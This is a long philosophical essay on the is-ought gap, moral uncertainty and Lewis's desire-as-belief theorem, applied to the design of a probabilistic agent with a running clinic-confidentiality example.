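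Philosophers usually interpret the is-ought gap as the thesis that no set of purely factual premises entails a substantive moral conclusion. Magnus and Mandle (2014) warn in *What kind of is-ought gap is there* that Hume may have cared more about where moral concepts come from than about arguments that use them. But the thesis about inference is the one that matters for an agent that updates its beliefs.

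### Prior's counterexample

Without the word "substantive", the thesis is false. The logician Arthur Prior showed this in 1960 with the following argument:

1. Tea is a common drink in England.
2. So either tea is a common drink in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.

The argument is valid, because "P or Q" follows from P for any Q. If the conclusion counts as a moral claim, then a moral claim follows from a fact about tea. If it counts as factual instead, because it doesn't license shooting anybody, we can use it as a premise alongside another factual premise, "Tea is not a common drink in England". Together they entail that every New Zealander ought to be shot, which is clearly a moral claim. So however we classify the "either/or" sentence, some argument leads from "is" to "ought".

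One repair limits the thesis to conclusions that simply state what someone ought to do. Singer (2015), in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*, argues that this is both too narrow and too broad. It is too narrow because it leaves out "Either Jane ought to eat tomato soup, or Ange ought to buy garlic bread", which facts alone shouldn't entail. It is too broad because of an example that Singer traces to Gideon Rosen, in which "flurg" means "do something one ought not do in front of children". "Lauren is in front of children" then entails "Lauren ought not flurg", a conclusion of the simple kind that the repaired thesis covers.

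Another repair sets aside conclusions whose moral content is vacuous, meaning that the argument would still be valid if we replaced that content with anything else. Prior's first argument, for example, is still valid if it ends with "or every New Zealander plays the flute".

Singer's own repair is to claim that factual premises never entail a *relevantly* normative conclusion, meaning one that tells us something about what ought to happen in the situations the premises describe. To prove this, Singer represents the content of a sentence as a set of pairs ⟨w, n⟩, where w is a possible world and n is a norm, a complete plan for what to do in every situation. A sentence is factual if it is "norm-invariant", meaning that if it allows a world with one norm, it allows that world with every norm. The theorem is that if consistent norm-invariant premises entail a conclusion C, then the premises combined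 with C are also norm-invariant.

The proof is that the premises entail C, so C allows every pair that they allow, and adding it removes nothing and leaves the set norm-invariant. In Prior's first argument, the conclusion excludes only pairs in which tea-drinking is uncommon, so it gives no moral guidance to anyone who accepts the premise. His second argument is no longer a problem, because the "either/or" sentence is not norm-invariant, so one of the premises was already normative. Lauren learns only that she ought not do what she ought not do.

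This proof covers deduction. Singer points out that a looser logic could permit the step from "snow is white" to "Rachel ought to donate to charity". An agent that updates probabilities uses a logic of this kind, so whether its moral beliefs respond to facts depends on how somebody set it up.

### What an observation can change

The clinic agent's two variables behave much like Singer's pairs. If they are independent and a scan proves the driver ill, the scan rules out every pair with a healthy driver. This leaves a probability of 0.12 for illness with the welfare view and 0.08 for illness with the confidentiality view. Dividing each by their total of 0.2 gives 0.6 and 0.4, the same probabilities the two moral views had before the scan.

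Facts can still settle what the agent should do. If the scan shows that the driver is well, the agent should stay silent on both views, so its moral doubt no longer affects the choice. But it can conclude this only because it already accepted, on either view, that it should stay silent about a healthy driver. Singer makes the same point about Rachel, who is undecided about donating. If a new fact settles the question, she must already have accepted a conditional that connects the fact to donating. Philosophers call such a conditional a bridge principle.

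For an observation to move the moral credences themselves, the agent needs an assumption about how likely that observation would be if each view were correct. Suppose its designers assume that the ethics committee would approve a breach of confidence with probability 0.8 if the welfare view is correct and 0.3 if the confidentiality view is. When the committee approves one, the agent's credence in the welfare view becomes

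0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.8.

A designer who thought the committee usually ruled wrongly might swap the two probabilities, and the same ruling would then lower the credence to 0.18 / 0.5 = 0.36. More rulings would not show which designer was right. If the committee went on to approve 80% of breaches, one agent would become nearly certain of the welfare view and the other nearly certain of the confidentiality view, and the committee's record would match what each agent expected.

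So someone has to build in an assumption that connects facts to moral conclusions, as Abel and colleagues did by making the companion in Cake or Death reliable. In a system trained on human feedback, the assumption is usually that human approval is evidence that something is right.

Magnus and Mandle would say that this leaves a choice about where to put the assumption. They compare the choice to one in scientific inference. Chemists who melt one sample of bismuth infer the melting point of all bismuth, but they don't generalise from one sample of wax, because the composition of wax varies. They could make the bismuth argument deductive by adding the premise "all samples of an element melt at the same temperature", or they could follow a rule that permits the inference without it. The risk of error is the same either way. Similarly, if I see Nate about to walk into an open pit, I can infer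 directly that I ought to warn him, or I can reason from the premise that one should warn people about pits. There is an is-ought gap only if we insist on stating the moral premise instead of allowing the rule. Magnus and Mandle conclude that the gap is a practical matter. They think the rule is better in an emergency, but that it is better to state the premise in a dispute, because people can then argue about whether it is true.

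That is good advice for designers, though they still have to choose the rule. A neural network trained directly on approval ratings follows the rule "what people approve of is right" without representing it anywhere. The clinic agent's assumption is explicit in two numbers, 0.8 and 0.3, and a staff member who thinks the committee is mainly afraid of lawsuits can change them.

### The naturalistic fallacy in value learning

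Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, argue that systems that get their ethics from data about human behaviour derive an "ought" from an "is", which they call the "naturalistic fallacy". One of their examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to converse from Twitter users and soon repeated their racist remarks. The fact that people behave in racist ways does not imply that anyone ought to behave that way.

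Kim and colleagues doubt that learning from better people would solve the problem, because research on ethical behaviour finds unconscious prejudice and self-serving bias almost everywhere, and the moral judgments of professional ethicists are about as vulnerable as anyone else's. A designer would also need a moral standard to decide whose behaviour is good enough to copy, and the data can't supply that standard without circularity. Kim and colleagues accept that adding the premise "machines ought to have our values" would connect the facts to a moral conclusion, but they say the same problem then arises for the new premise, because we can ask which facts justify it.

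Their remedy is to take the principles from ethical theory and let the machine learn only facts. The system's decisions take the form of "action plans", in which an agent will do a certain act for certain reasons. An ethical principle implies a "test proposition" that must be true for the plan to be ethical. Machine learning, or any other kind of observation, determines whether it is true.

Their main example is a generalisation principle, in the tradition of Immanuel Kant. If C stands for the agent's reasons and A for the act, the test proposition for agent a is

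◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) ),

where P means "it is physically possible that" and ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that". In words, a must be able to believe that everyone with these reasons could do the same thing while a's own reasons still held and a acted on them. Someone who steals a watch because it is on open display and easy to get away with fails the test. If everyone did this, shops would install security and the thief could no longer get away with it. Whether shops would really react that way is a factual question, which one could put to shop owners. An ambulance driver who used the siren on every trip to arrive sooner would fail for a similar reason, if other drivers would come to ignore sirens.

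The clinic agent could test the plan "notify the employer, because the driver has confided these symptoms and a report would protect passengers". If every clinic did this, drivers might stop confiding in clinics, leaving clinics with nothing to report. A survey of drivers would provide evidence about whether they would stop. Whatever the survey finds, the moral principle stays fixed and only the factual part of the agent learns.

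This division is clean, but it can lose the probabilities estimated on the factual side, because the test propositions are only true or false. Kim and colleagues describe a driver who can brake for a pedestrian only at the risk of a crash with the car behind. On their account, braking respects the autonomy of the driver behind because it is *possible* that no crash will follow, even if that is improbable. Braking would pass the same test if the chance of a crash were 99%. Changing the clinic agent's 0.2 to 0.02 or 0.9 would likewise make no difference.

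The agent also can't correct a mistaken principle, because no evidence reaches its moral side. Kim and colleagues ask what justifies the premise, and that question applies to their own principles too. They derive these principles from the universality of reason, the idea that a reason for one person is a reason for anyone in the same position, and they explicitly leave the defence of that tradition to others.

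A learner commits the fallacy if it treats human behaviour as the standard of what is right, but not if it treats behaviour as fallible evidence and its designer acknowledges the assumption that makes it evidence. Kim and colleagues allow that a system can learn norms from experience without committing the fallacy, provided that ethical principles validate what it learns. Both approaches therefore start from a moral premise that no data supports. That premise could be "approval is evidence of rightness" or "act only on reasons that everyone could act on", and the designer has to defend whichever one the system uses.

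### Whether factual beliefs already depend on norms

A more radical challenge is that an agent has no purely factual beliefs to begin with, because every justified "is" rests on some "ought". Terence Cuneo has defended moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, with a similar argument. One version goes like this:

1. An agent that can reflect on its beliefs regards a belief as justified only if it thinks that whatever produced the belief works well.
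2. The agent's own reasoning helped to produce the belief, so it must think that its own reasoning works well.
3. Reasoning rarely works well by accident, so the agent must think that it is trying to reason well.
4. To try to do something is to accept, in some sense, that one ought to do it.
5. So any reflective agent with justified factual beliefs accepts at least one "ought".

Checking a mathematical proof is the most persuasive example. Nobody can justifiably believe they have checked a proof unless they tried to read the symbols correctly and follow each step.

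Critics object that cats navigate rooms well without a view about what their eyes ought to do, and that a theorem-proving program produces true theorems without accepting any norms. Defenders reply that a cat does not justify its beliefs to itself, and that a mathematician who relies on the program must follow norms to make sure it works. This reply saves the argument by restricting it to agents that reflect on their own reliability, and most people seldom do. Other critics target premise 4. A thermostat tries, in a way, to keep a room at 20 degrees. If that is enough for accepting an "ought", the conclusion is true but has little to do with Hume.

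Probability theory partly supports Premise 1. Suppose a scanner reports "ill" for every driver, healthy or not. An agent that knows this and starts with a credence of 0.2 in illness must still have a credence of 0.2 after the report. To learn from an instrument, an agent has to believe that the instrument is reliable. But a belief such as "this scanner is right 95% of the time" is itself factual, and so are the agent's beliefs about its own reasoning.

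The remaining norms have the form "if you want accurate beliefs, check your proofs", and they belong with the factual objective. Defenders of the argument say that some of these norms are also ethical. For instance, a mathematician who publishes fraudulent proofs corrupts the journals that all mathematicians rely on. The clinic agent depends on the honesty of whoever ran the scan, but it needs only a true belief that this person was honest, and it could have that belief without caring about honesty.

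The argument does show that the factual side of an agent needs built-in assumptions too, since no number of past sunrises entails another one tomorrow. But the agent can get evidence that a factual assumption is wrong. If the designers overrate the scanner, drivers it cleared will later have blackouts, and the agent can notice the mismatch. It gets no such evidence if they overrate the ethics committee's moral insight, because it will predict the committee's rulings well and never observe anything that counts as a surprise about right and wrong.

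### From ought to is

Inference in the other direction is easier to carry out and harder to justify. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 that fish feel pain. Its credence that farming them is permissible is 0.1 if they do and 0.95 if they don't, which makes 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525 overall. The agent then comes to accept that fish farming is permissible. By the ordinary rule for updating, its credence that fish feel pain becomes

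0.5 × 0.1 / 0.525 ≈ 0.095.

The agent is now over 90% sure that fish feel no pain, and it hasn't examined a single fish.

The clinic agent can do the same. Silence is best on either view if the driver is well, and also best if the driver is ill and the confidentiality view is correct. The agent's credence that silence is best is therefore 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. If it became convinced that silence was best, its credence that the driver is ill would fall from 0.2 to 0.08 / 0.88, or about 0.09. Since its task objective already favours silence, any bias from the task in its moral judgments would also lower its credence that the driver is ill.

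People reason like this more often than they admit. Vacchablogga's blog post *Deriving an 'is' from an 'ought'* (2024) parodies it. Someone believes that we must help those in need if we can, but that they personally have no duty to give money away because no charity is effective. When shown evidence of effective charities, they reject it because, if it were right, they would have a duty to give. The post lists philosophers who argue in much the same way about metaphysics, and Barber wrote a 2019 article on whether metaphysical theories can be refuted on moral grounds.

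Barber (2013), in *Science's Immunity to Moral Refutation*, starts from the observation that moral convictions don't seem to count as evidence against scientific theories. Moral anti-realists, who deny that there are objective moral truths we can know, can easily explain this by saying that moral claims are a defective source of information about anything. Basl and Coons (2017), in *Ought to Is*, reply that if people secretly thought all moral claims were false or unfounded, they would object to the moral premises, but they accept those premises and object only to inferring a factual conclusion from them. People also accept the inference when the premises are certain or merely stipulated. The anti-realist explanation would also be awkward for the clinic agent, because giving a moral view a credence of 0.6 treats it as something that could be true.

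Barber's alternative, which moral realists can adopt, divides moral judgments into general principles that we know without observation and particular verdicts that we derive from those principles plus facts. "Farming fish is permissible" is a particular verdict. Anyone who believes it has presumably assumed that fish suffer little, so using it to show that they suffer little is circular. The drawback, as Barber acknowledges, is that judgments about particular cases have no evidential weight of their own.

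Basl and Coons keep the diagnosis of circularity without that drawback. They imagine a father who has overslept and hears his hungry children. He judges that he should get out of bed, but he also knows that he shouldn't if there is a weight-sensitive bomb under the mattress, so he concludes that there is no bomb. His moral judgment may be reasonable, and he needn't have derived it from any principle, but it was a response to the situation he thought he was in. If he was already assuming there was no bomb, the judgment gives him no further reason to believe it. If he wasn't, he was entitled only to "I should get up, provided there is no bomb".

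Basl and Coons call the general principle mediated access. If a moral claim depends on some fact, then grounds for the moral claim support the fact only if they would support it independently. Basl and Coons don't prove this, but rejecting it would mean accepting the father's method of detecting bombs. In the fish example, a feeling that farming is acceptable supports the absence of pain only if the feeling somehow responds to whether fish are in pain, so a feeling that comes from having always eaten fish doesn't support it.

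Some inferences from "ought" to "is" use only general principles, and these need a different diagnosis. Basl and Coons describe a student, Smart Alec, who is convinced that maximising utility is never wrong and that killing an innocent child is always wrong. He deduces that killing an innocent child never maximises utility. Neither premise seems to depend on how the world happens to be. But if both hold in every possible situation, then killing an innocent child *could not* maximise utility, and we can easily describe situations where it would. So at least one premise is false. Alec can't be more confident in both principles together than in the claim they entail, that killing an innocent child could never maximise utility. If his credence in that claim is 0.01, he can't coherently have a credence of 0.6 in each principle, because the rules of probability would then require a credence of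 at least 0.2 in both together.

The clinic agent avoids Alec's mistake because it assumes that only one of its moral views is correct and never combines principles from different views. It can still make the father's mistake.

### Blocking the inference

Vacchablogga suggests always revising moral beliefs when they conflict with factual ones. An engineer could enforce this by blocking the flow of evidence from moral variables to factual ones, so that the agent's credence that fish feel pain stays at 0.5 whatever it concludes about farming. But the agent's credences are then inconsistent. It is certain that farming is permissible and thinks it 50% likely that fish feel pain, which commits it to thinking that farming is permissible even if they do, yet its credence in that is still 0.1.

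If anyone could settle bets on morality, such an agent would lose money for certain. By its own credences, it should be willing to make three deals:

- It pays 90p for a ticket worth £1 if farming is wrong, with a refund if fish feel no pain.
- It gives away, for nothing, a ticket worth £1 if farming is wrong.
- It pays 45p for a ticket worth 90p if fish feel pain.

The agent ends up at least 45p worse off, whatever the truth about fish and about morality. The engineer could restore coherence by raising the 0.1 to 1, but the agent would then be certain that farming fish is fine however much they suffer, and a vague feeling of approval is far too weak to justify that certainty.

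A better design follows from the mediated access principle. The mistake was to let the agent learn "farming is permissible" directly. That verdict depends on a fact about fish and on a moral principle about how much their pain matters, so evidence should affect the verdict only by changing the agent's credence in one or the other. Suppose the agent reads a good argument that fish pain matters less than it thought, and its credence that farming is permissible if fish feel pain rises from 0.1 to 0.6. Its overall credence in permissibility rises to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.775, while its credence that fish feel pain stays at 0.5. The agent can learn from the argument and remain coherent, as long as it treats the moral principle and the fact as independent.

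Human feedback is hard to interpret because it is usually only a verdict. A person clicks to approve an act without saying whether the reason was a belief about fish or about ethics. Vacchablogga, following an example by Cian Dorr, allows that testimony can sometimes support a step from "ought" to "is", probably because a reliable witness already knows the relevant facts. If the people who approve of fish farming are experts on the nervous systems of fish, their approval is some evidence that fish don't suffer. If they know no more about fish than the agent does, the agent should leave its credence that fish suffer at 0.5. An agent that learns from verdicts therefore needs to model both what its teachers know and what they value.

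## What moral confidence is

When the ethics committee approves a breach of confidentiality, the clinic agent's credence in the welfare view rises from 0.6 to 0.8. That calculation assumes that moral confidence is a credence. Some philosophers think it is closer to a desire, and some designers of artificial agents set it by counting the people who hold each view. These accounts differ on what would make 0.6 the right number and what should change it.

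### A credence in a moral claim

We usually measure someone's credence by finding out how they would bet. If Ann would pay up to 20p for a ticket worth £1 if the bus driver is ill, her credence that the driver is ill is about 0.2. A scan can settle that bet, but nothing can settle a bet on whether the welfare view is correct. Anyone who expects never to collect should pay nothing for a £1 ticket on the welfare view, whether their credence in it is 0.1 or 0.9.

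A bookmaker could let the ethics committee decide who wins, but the price would then measure a belief about the committee. The designers put the probability of approval at 0.8 if the welfare view is true and 0.3 if the other view is. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in the welfare view therefore has a credence of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6 that the committee will approve, and would pay up to 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it does. The two credences are equal only by coincidence. With a credence of 0.8 in the welfare view, the agent would pay up to 70p, and if it were certain of the view, it would pay up to 80p. Anyone who knew the designers' two figures could calculate the moral credence from the price, but no observation can test those figures.

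Ordinary choices are not a much better guide, because they depend on both how confident someone is that an act is wrong and how much it would matter to them if it were. Suppose someone gives up a meal worth £10 to them because it contains meat. They might have a credence of 0.1 that eating it is a wrong they would pay £100 to avoid, or a credence of 0.5 that it is one they would pay £20 to avoid.

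A programmer can store 0.6 in a variable that anyone can read, but the number counts as a credence in a moral view because of how the agent uses it. The agent keeps its credences in this view and its rivals summing to 1, updates them on evidence by the rules of probability, and uses them to weight what each view recommends.

Many people would accept that a candidate has an 83% chance of winning an election but be suspicious of a 35% chance that utilitarianism is true. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, explains why the second figure makes no sense on most readings of "chance". If a probability measures what could have happened, a basic moral principle must have a probability of 1 or 0, because philosophers usually take such a principle to be true in every possible world or in none. If evidence works by ruling out possible worlds, there can be no evidence for or against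 the principle. The probability cannot be a frequency either, because the principle is not true only some of the time.

Sepielli thinks it is not quite enough to treat the 35% as somebody's level of confidence. Whether the confidence is reasonable seems to matter, since we would not excuse a Nazi's crimes just because he was very confident in the moral view behind them. People also don't usually decide what to do by inspecting their own minds. Someone certain that a bridge is unsafe reasons from "the bridge is unsafe", not from "I believe that the bridge is unsafe".

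Sepielli's alternative depends on the difference between reporting a state of mind and expressing it. "I am 70% confident that she will win" reports a credence. "There is a 70% probability that she will win" can express the same credence without mentioning the speaker, just as "she will win" expresses a full belief. Sepielli calls this kind of probability *epistemic*. Claims about epistemic probability can be mistaken no matter how confident the speaker is, and they imply nothing about frequencies or possible worlds, so there is no general reason a moral claim couldn't have an epistemic probability of 0.35.

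One of Sepielli's examples concerns the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm we intend is harder to justify than harm we merely foresee. If the doctrine is false, it is more likely that you ought to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, but not certain, because pushing him might be wrong for some other reason. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in the doctrine, and its credence that you ought to push is 0.05 if the doctrine is true and 0.4 if it is false. Its overall credence that you ought to push is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.225, and learning that the doctrine is false would raise it to 0.4.

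Sepielli acknowledges a difficulty with this account. Relative to all the facts, every truth has a probability of 1. A tossed coin has a 0.5 probability of landing heads only because we leave out some facts, such as the exact forces on it. It is hard to say which facts we should leave out in ethics, where no feature is too small to see and where, according to many philosophers, we can know every basic truth by reflection alone. Sepielli suggests that some of these truths may be harder to reach than others, but does not develop the idea. Arithmetic gives it some support, since some arithmetical truths take far more work to reach. Even so, the account shows only that a moral claim can have a probability like 0.6, not why the clinic agent should start with 0.6 instead of 0.5.

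### A state of desire or approval

Non-cognitivists deny that moral judgments are beliefs. On their view, to judge that lying is wrong is to have something like a desire that people not lie. If they are right, a moral judgment cannot be a credence, and moral confidence must be some feature of a desire.

In 2002 the philosopher Michael Smith argued that desires do not have enough features. Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, and Makins (2021), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, both set out the argument before replying to it. According to Smith, moral judgments vary in three ways:

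- *Certitude* is how confident someone is. Makins is more confident that it is right to save a drowning child than that one should give most of one's wealth to overseas charities.
- *Importance* is how good or bad someone judges a thing to be. One can be equally confident that lying and torture are wrong but think torture much worse.
- *Robustness* is how stable the confidence is as new information comes in.

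Desires vary only in strength and in stability over time. Stability can account for robustness, but strength cannot account for both certitude and importance, because these vary independently. For example, someone may be sure that breaking a small promise is slightly wrong but only faintly suspect that eating meat is atrocious.

A non-cognitivist might try to treat certitude as a kind of stability. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a person can swing from one strong moral opinion to another depending on which newspaper they read, and be very confident each time. Stability can also increase without any change in certitude. Someone who doubts that insects have moral rights might study the question for years and end up with the same credence, held much more firmly.

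Other replies add a further attitude. One suggests that judging that you should keep promises is wanting to want to keep them. The strength of your desire to keep them is then importance, and the strength of your desire to have that desire is certitude. Smith objected that the reverse assignment would be equally natural. MacAskill and colleagues add a counterexample. If a demon threatens to harm your family unless you want to keep your promises, you will strongly want to have that desire, but you will be no more certain that promises matter.

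On Lenman's own account, to judge that you ought to keep promises is, roughly, to want to do what an improved version of yourself would want, and to believe that this improved self would want you to keep them. "Improved" might mean fully informed and very clever. Certitude is your confidence that the improved self would have this desire, and importance is how strong you think the desire would be. This supplies a third dimension, but MacAskill and colleagues object that it is the wrong kind, because what a better-informed self would want is a factual question. You could be certain of the answer and still doubt whether that self would be right. Lenman partly anticipates the objection by allowing several ideals of improvement. A religious believer might respect the wishes of both a fully informed self and a perfectly obedient one, and wonder whether the two would agree. But whether they would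 agree is also a factual question about what imaginary people would want.

Michael Ridge tried to fill this gap by making certitude also depend on how strongly you want to do what your ideal adviser would approve of, compared with your other desires. MacAskill and colleagues point out that falling in love would then make you less certain about ethics. Suppose your desire to follow the adviser and your other desires both have an average strength of 5. If love raises the average of the other desires to 10, the relative strength of your moral desire falls from 1 to 0.5, although your moral views haven't changed. If certitude depended on the desire's absolute strength instead, depression would take away your moral certainty, because it weakens desires in general.

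In *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, Sepielli (2012) uses an attitude called "being for", which Mark Schroeder introduced to explain the logic of moral language. If you are very certain that tax evasion is a minor wrong, you are strongly for mildly blaming people who do it. If you faintly suspect that eating factory-farmed chicken is a major wrong, you are weakly for strongly blaming people who eat it. The strength of the attitude and the strength of the blame can vary independently, as Smith's argument requires. Sepielli argues that any non-cognitivist theory that has a chance of explaining how moral words work inside complex sentences can also meet Smith's challenge.

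According to MacAskill and colleagues, listlessness is still a problem for this account, since a listless person may be less for blaming anyone without becoming less certain of anything. Credences also have a maximum of 1, while desires have no obvious maximum. Sepielli sets one by saying that everybody is fully for *either blaming or not blaming* a given act. But then someone who is almost certain that promise-breaking is wrong must prefer "blame it or don't" to "blame it", and it is hard to see what such a preference could mean. Finally, people can be more certain that 2 + 2 = 4 than that utilitarianism is true. This comparison makes sense if both are beliefs, but it is unclear how to compare the strength of a belief with the strength of a desire.

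Makins argues that ordinary desires already have the missing dimension. In Plato's *Republic*, Leontius passes some corpses and badly wants both to look and to look away. A single scale from "wants to look" to "wants not to look" would put him in the middle, along with people who don't care. Since 1972, psychologists have often measured the positive and negative sides of an attitude separately, which distinguishes ambivalence from indifference. One common formula subtracts the gap between the two scores from their average. If Leontius scores 4 on both sides, his ambivalence is 4, while an indifferent passer-by who scores 0 on both has an ambivalence of 0. Makins proposes that moral doubt is ambivalence. Ambivalence comes in degrees and can change over time, and studies of diet, smoking and drug use have found that more ambivalent people are less likely to act on their attitudes.

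Treating moral uncertainty as ambivalence is probably the most natural of the non-cognitivist replies, and the only one with a tested measure. It suits Makins's main example, a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who was torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. But ambivalence and doubt can occur separately. A doctor may be sure that it is right to break a promise to save a life and still feel the pull of the promise, while someone with a credence of 0.5 that insects matter may have no feelings about them. Makins grants that giving a credence to each moral theory looks like uncertainty and not ambivalence, but replies that hardly anyone except a few moral philosophers thinks this way. That reply doesn't cover the clinic agent, which does give a credence to each theory.

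MacAskill and colleagues, writing before Makins, conclude that non-cognitivists face "considerable obstacles" but do not claim the task is impossible. A designer can partly avoid the dispute, because a program can store certitude and importance as separate numbers whatever human moral judgments turn out to be. The dispute still matters if the agent learns from human approval. A disapproval rating of 3 out of 10 might come from someone who is sure an act is slightly wrong or from someone who faintly suspects it is terrible. An agent that stores only the rating cannot distinguish these people, even though a good argument might change the second person's rating to 10.

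### A share of the people who hold a view

Szabo and Modgil's credences are mostly shares of a population, and the credences in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* can come from a survey. Shares are easy to measure, unlike confidence, and they obey the rules of probability if everyone must choose exactly one theory. But they measure how far people disagree rather than how confident anyone is.

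Suppose all 100 people in a town have a credence of 0.6 in the welfare view. Everyone favours that view, so its share is 100%, even though nobody is sure of it. In a second town, 60 people are certain of the welfare view and 40 are certain of the confidentiality view, so the welfare view's share is 60%, even though nobody has any doubt. The towns would also respond differently to evidence. If people in both towns trusted the ethics committee as much as the clinic agent does, the committee's approval of a breach would raise everyone's credence in the first town to 0.8. It would change nobody's credence in the second town, because people who are already certain do not update.

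Counting only experts does not remove the difference. Suppose each expert independently has a 60% chance of picking the correct view, and an agent starts with even credences. If six out of ten experts favour the welfare view, the odds on it become (0.6 / 0.4)² = 2.25, which is a credence of 0.69. If 60 out of 100 favour it, the odds become (0.6 / 0.4)²⁰, or about 3,325 to 1. The share is 60% both times, but the agent should be mildly confident in one case and almost certain in the other. (Real experts read the same books and teach each other, so the second figure is far too high.)

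A share may still be the right number for a different purpose. If a town wants its clinic to give each group of residents a proportionate say, the clinic should use the shares, however confident the residents are.

### Lewis's theorem

If moral confidence is a credence, a designer might put moral and factual propositions in the same probability function. The designer might then replace desires with beliefs about goodness, so that the agent values each thing exactly as much as it believes it to be good. David Lewis argued against tying desire to belief in this way, and his proof shows which assumptions the tie conflicts with.

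Let A be any proposition, such as "the clinic notified the employer", and let G be the proposition that A is good. To keep things simple, suppose everything is either good, with a value of 1, or not good, with a value of 0. The proposal, which Lewis called *desire as belief*, is that a rational agent's value for A is always

V(A) = P(G).

In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which Lewis used, the value of A is the average value of the worlds where A is true, weighted by how likely each world is given A:

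V(A) = Σ P(w | A) × u(w), summed over all worlds w.

Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, gives a short version of the proof:

1. Suppose the agent learns that A is true. The probability of each world given A stays the same, and so do the values u(w), so V(A) does not change.
2. By desire as belief, V(A) was P(G) before the agent learned A, and it is P(G | A) afterwards.
3. Therefore P(G | A) = P(G), which means that A and G are independent.
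4. Desire as belief is supposed to hold whatever the agent has learned, so A and G must remain independent after every update.

Step 3 is already strange. Weatherson (2018) points out in *Moral Uncertainty and Desire as Belief* that if someone we admire chooses to do A, their choice is some evidence that A is good. Step 4 is worse, because ordinary learning can destroy independence. Suppose the agent's credence is 0.5 that the clinic notified the employer and 0.4 that notifying was good, and the two are independent. A reviewer who has seen the file then says that this was not a case where the clinic rightly stayed silent. The agent learns that either the clinic notified the employer, or notifying would have been good, or both.

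| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Notified, and notifying was good | 0.2 | 0.286 |
| Notified, and notifying was not good | 0.3 | 0.429 |
| Did not notify, and notifying would have been good | 0.2 | 0.286 |
| Did not notify, and notifying would not have been good | 0.3 | 0 |

The remark rules out the last row, and the agent divides the probabilities of the other rows by their total, 0.7. Its credence that notifying was good rises to 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.571. But given that the clinic did notify, its credence that notifying was good is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, the same as before. Desire as belief requires these two credences to be equal.

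*Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) explains that weakening the proposal to near-equality does not help, because the gap can be large. If both credences start at 0.1, the same kind of remark raises the credence in G to 0.1 / 0.19 = 0.526 but leaves the credence in G given A at 0.1.

The theorem allows an agent to have factual and moral beliefs in one probability function, as Abel and colleagues' agent does. The contradiction arises only if the agent also uses its credence that A is good as its value for A, calculates values by Jeffrey's formula, and can learn any proposition. Each way of avoiding the contradiction gives up one of these conditions.

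### The escapes and what they cost

Perhaps the simplest change is to value A by P(G | A), how likely A is to be good given that it happens. In the example this value is 0.4 both before and after the reviewer's remark. Weatherson calls this the *evidential* version of acting on moral uncertainty and gives a case against it. Hero can do A or B. Her credence is 0.5 that A is good and 0.9 that B is, but she has an excellent record with acts like A, so if she does A she can be certain that it is good. Under the evidential rule she should do A, because 1 is more than 0.9. Yet it would be odd for Hero to choose A on the grounds that her choosing it would show that it is good. If an artificial agent's designers had assured it that its moral judgment was excellent, it could justify almost anything this way.

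*David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* (Byrne and Hájek, 1997) suggests changing the decision theory. In causal decision theory, the value of an act depends on what *would* happen if the agent did it, which can differ from what the agent would conclude after learning that it had done it. For example, if Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did, but if Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, Kennedy would probably have lived. Learning A can now change the value of A, so step 1 of the proof fails. In Weatherson's causal version, Hero should do B, which has the higher probability of being good.

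To use this escape, a designer has to build a model of what each act would cause, which many agents need anyway. But this may not be enough, because Williams shows that the contradiction returns in some forms of causal decision theory. For example, if an agent knows all the objective chances, a parallel proof applies to the chances themselves. One form avoids this by moving the probability of each world to the most similar world where the act takes place, but Williams thinks it has other faults. Byrne and Hájek suggest that Lewis's proof may apply only to hyper-idealised rational agents. That limit may exempt human beings, but it is less helpful to an engineer trying to build an agent that updates perfectly.

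Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep the decision theory and restrict what the agent can learn. They treat each world as a pair of a factual state f and an evaluative state e, with

P(f, e) = P(f) × P(e).

If A is purely factual and "A is good" is purely evaluative, then A and "A is good" are independent. They remain independent after the agent learns any purely factual proposition. The reviewer's remark in Lewis's case combined a fact with a value, so it is not a permitted update.

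This separates moral from factual variables as cleanly as possible, but it means that no fact can be evidence about what is good, so the ethics committee's ruling could not raise the clinic agent's credence from 0.6 to 0.8. Many moral claims also depend partly on facts. Whether it is good to notify the employer depends on whether the driver is ill, so a scan would change the agent's credence that notifying is good. Bradley and List accept that desire as belief is most plausible for fully detailed descriptions of the facts. They add that where facts and values are correlated, there is nothing wrong with valuing A differently after learning that it is true.

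Weatherson found another problem with treating worlds as pairs. Suppose the second member of each pair is 1 if that world is good and 0 if it isn't. With one factual proposition T, there are four worlds, and Hero gives each a credence of ¼. She then hears a moral argument that convinces her that it would be good if T were true, which rules out the bad world where T is true. The other three worlds each get ⅓, so the moral argument alone lowers her credence in T from ½ to ⅓.

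The remedy is to have the second member of the pair specify how good *every* factual state would be. There are then two factual states and four ways of valuing them, which makes eight worlds. The argument eliminates the four in which T would be bad, and T is true in two of the remaining four, so Hero's credence in T stays at ½. But the number of worlds grows very fast. With five yes-or-no facts there are 32 factual states and 2³², or more than four billion, ways of calling each one good or bad. The clinic agent avoids this growth by considering only two moral views, each of which scores every option for both an ill and a healthy driver. Weatherson has a more philosophical reservation, that many of these worlds differ in ways that wouldn't affect how Hero behaves.

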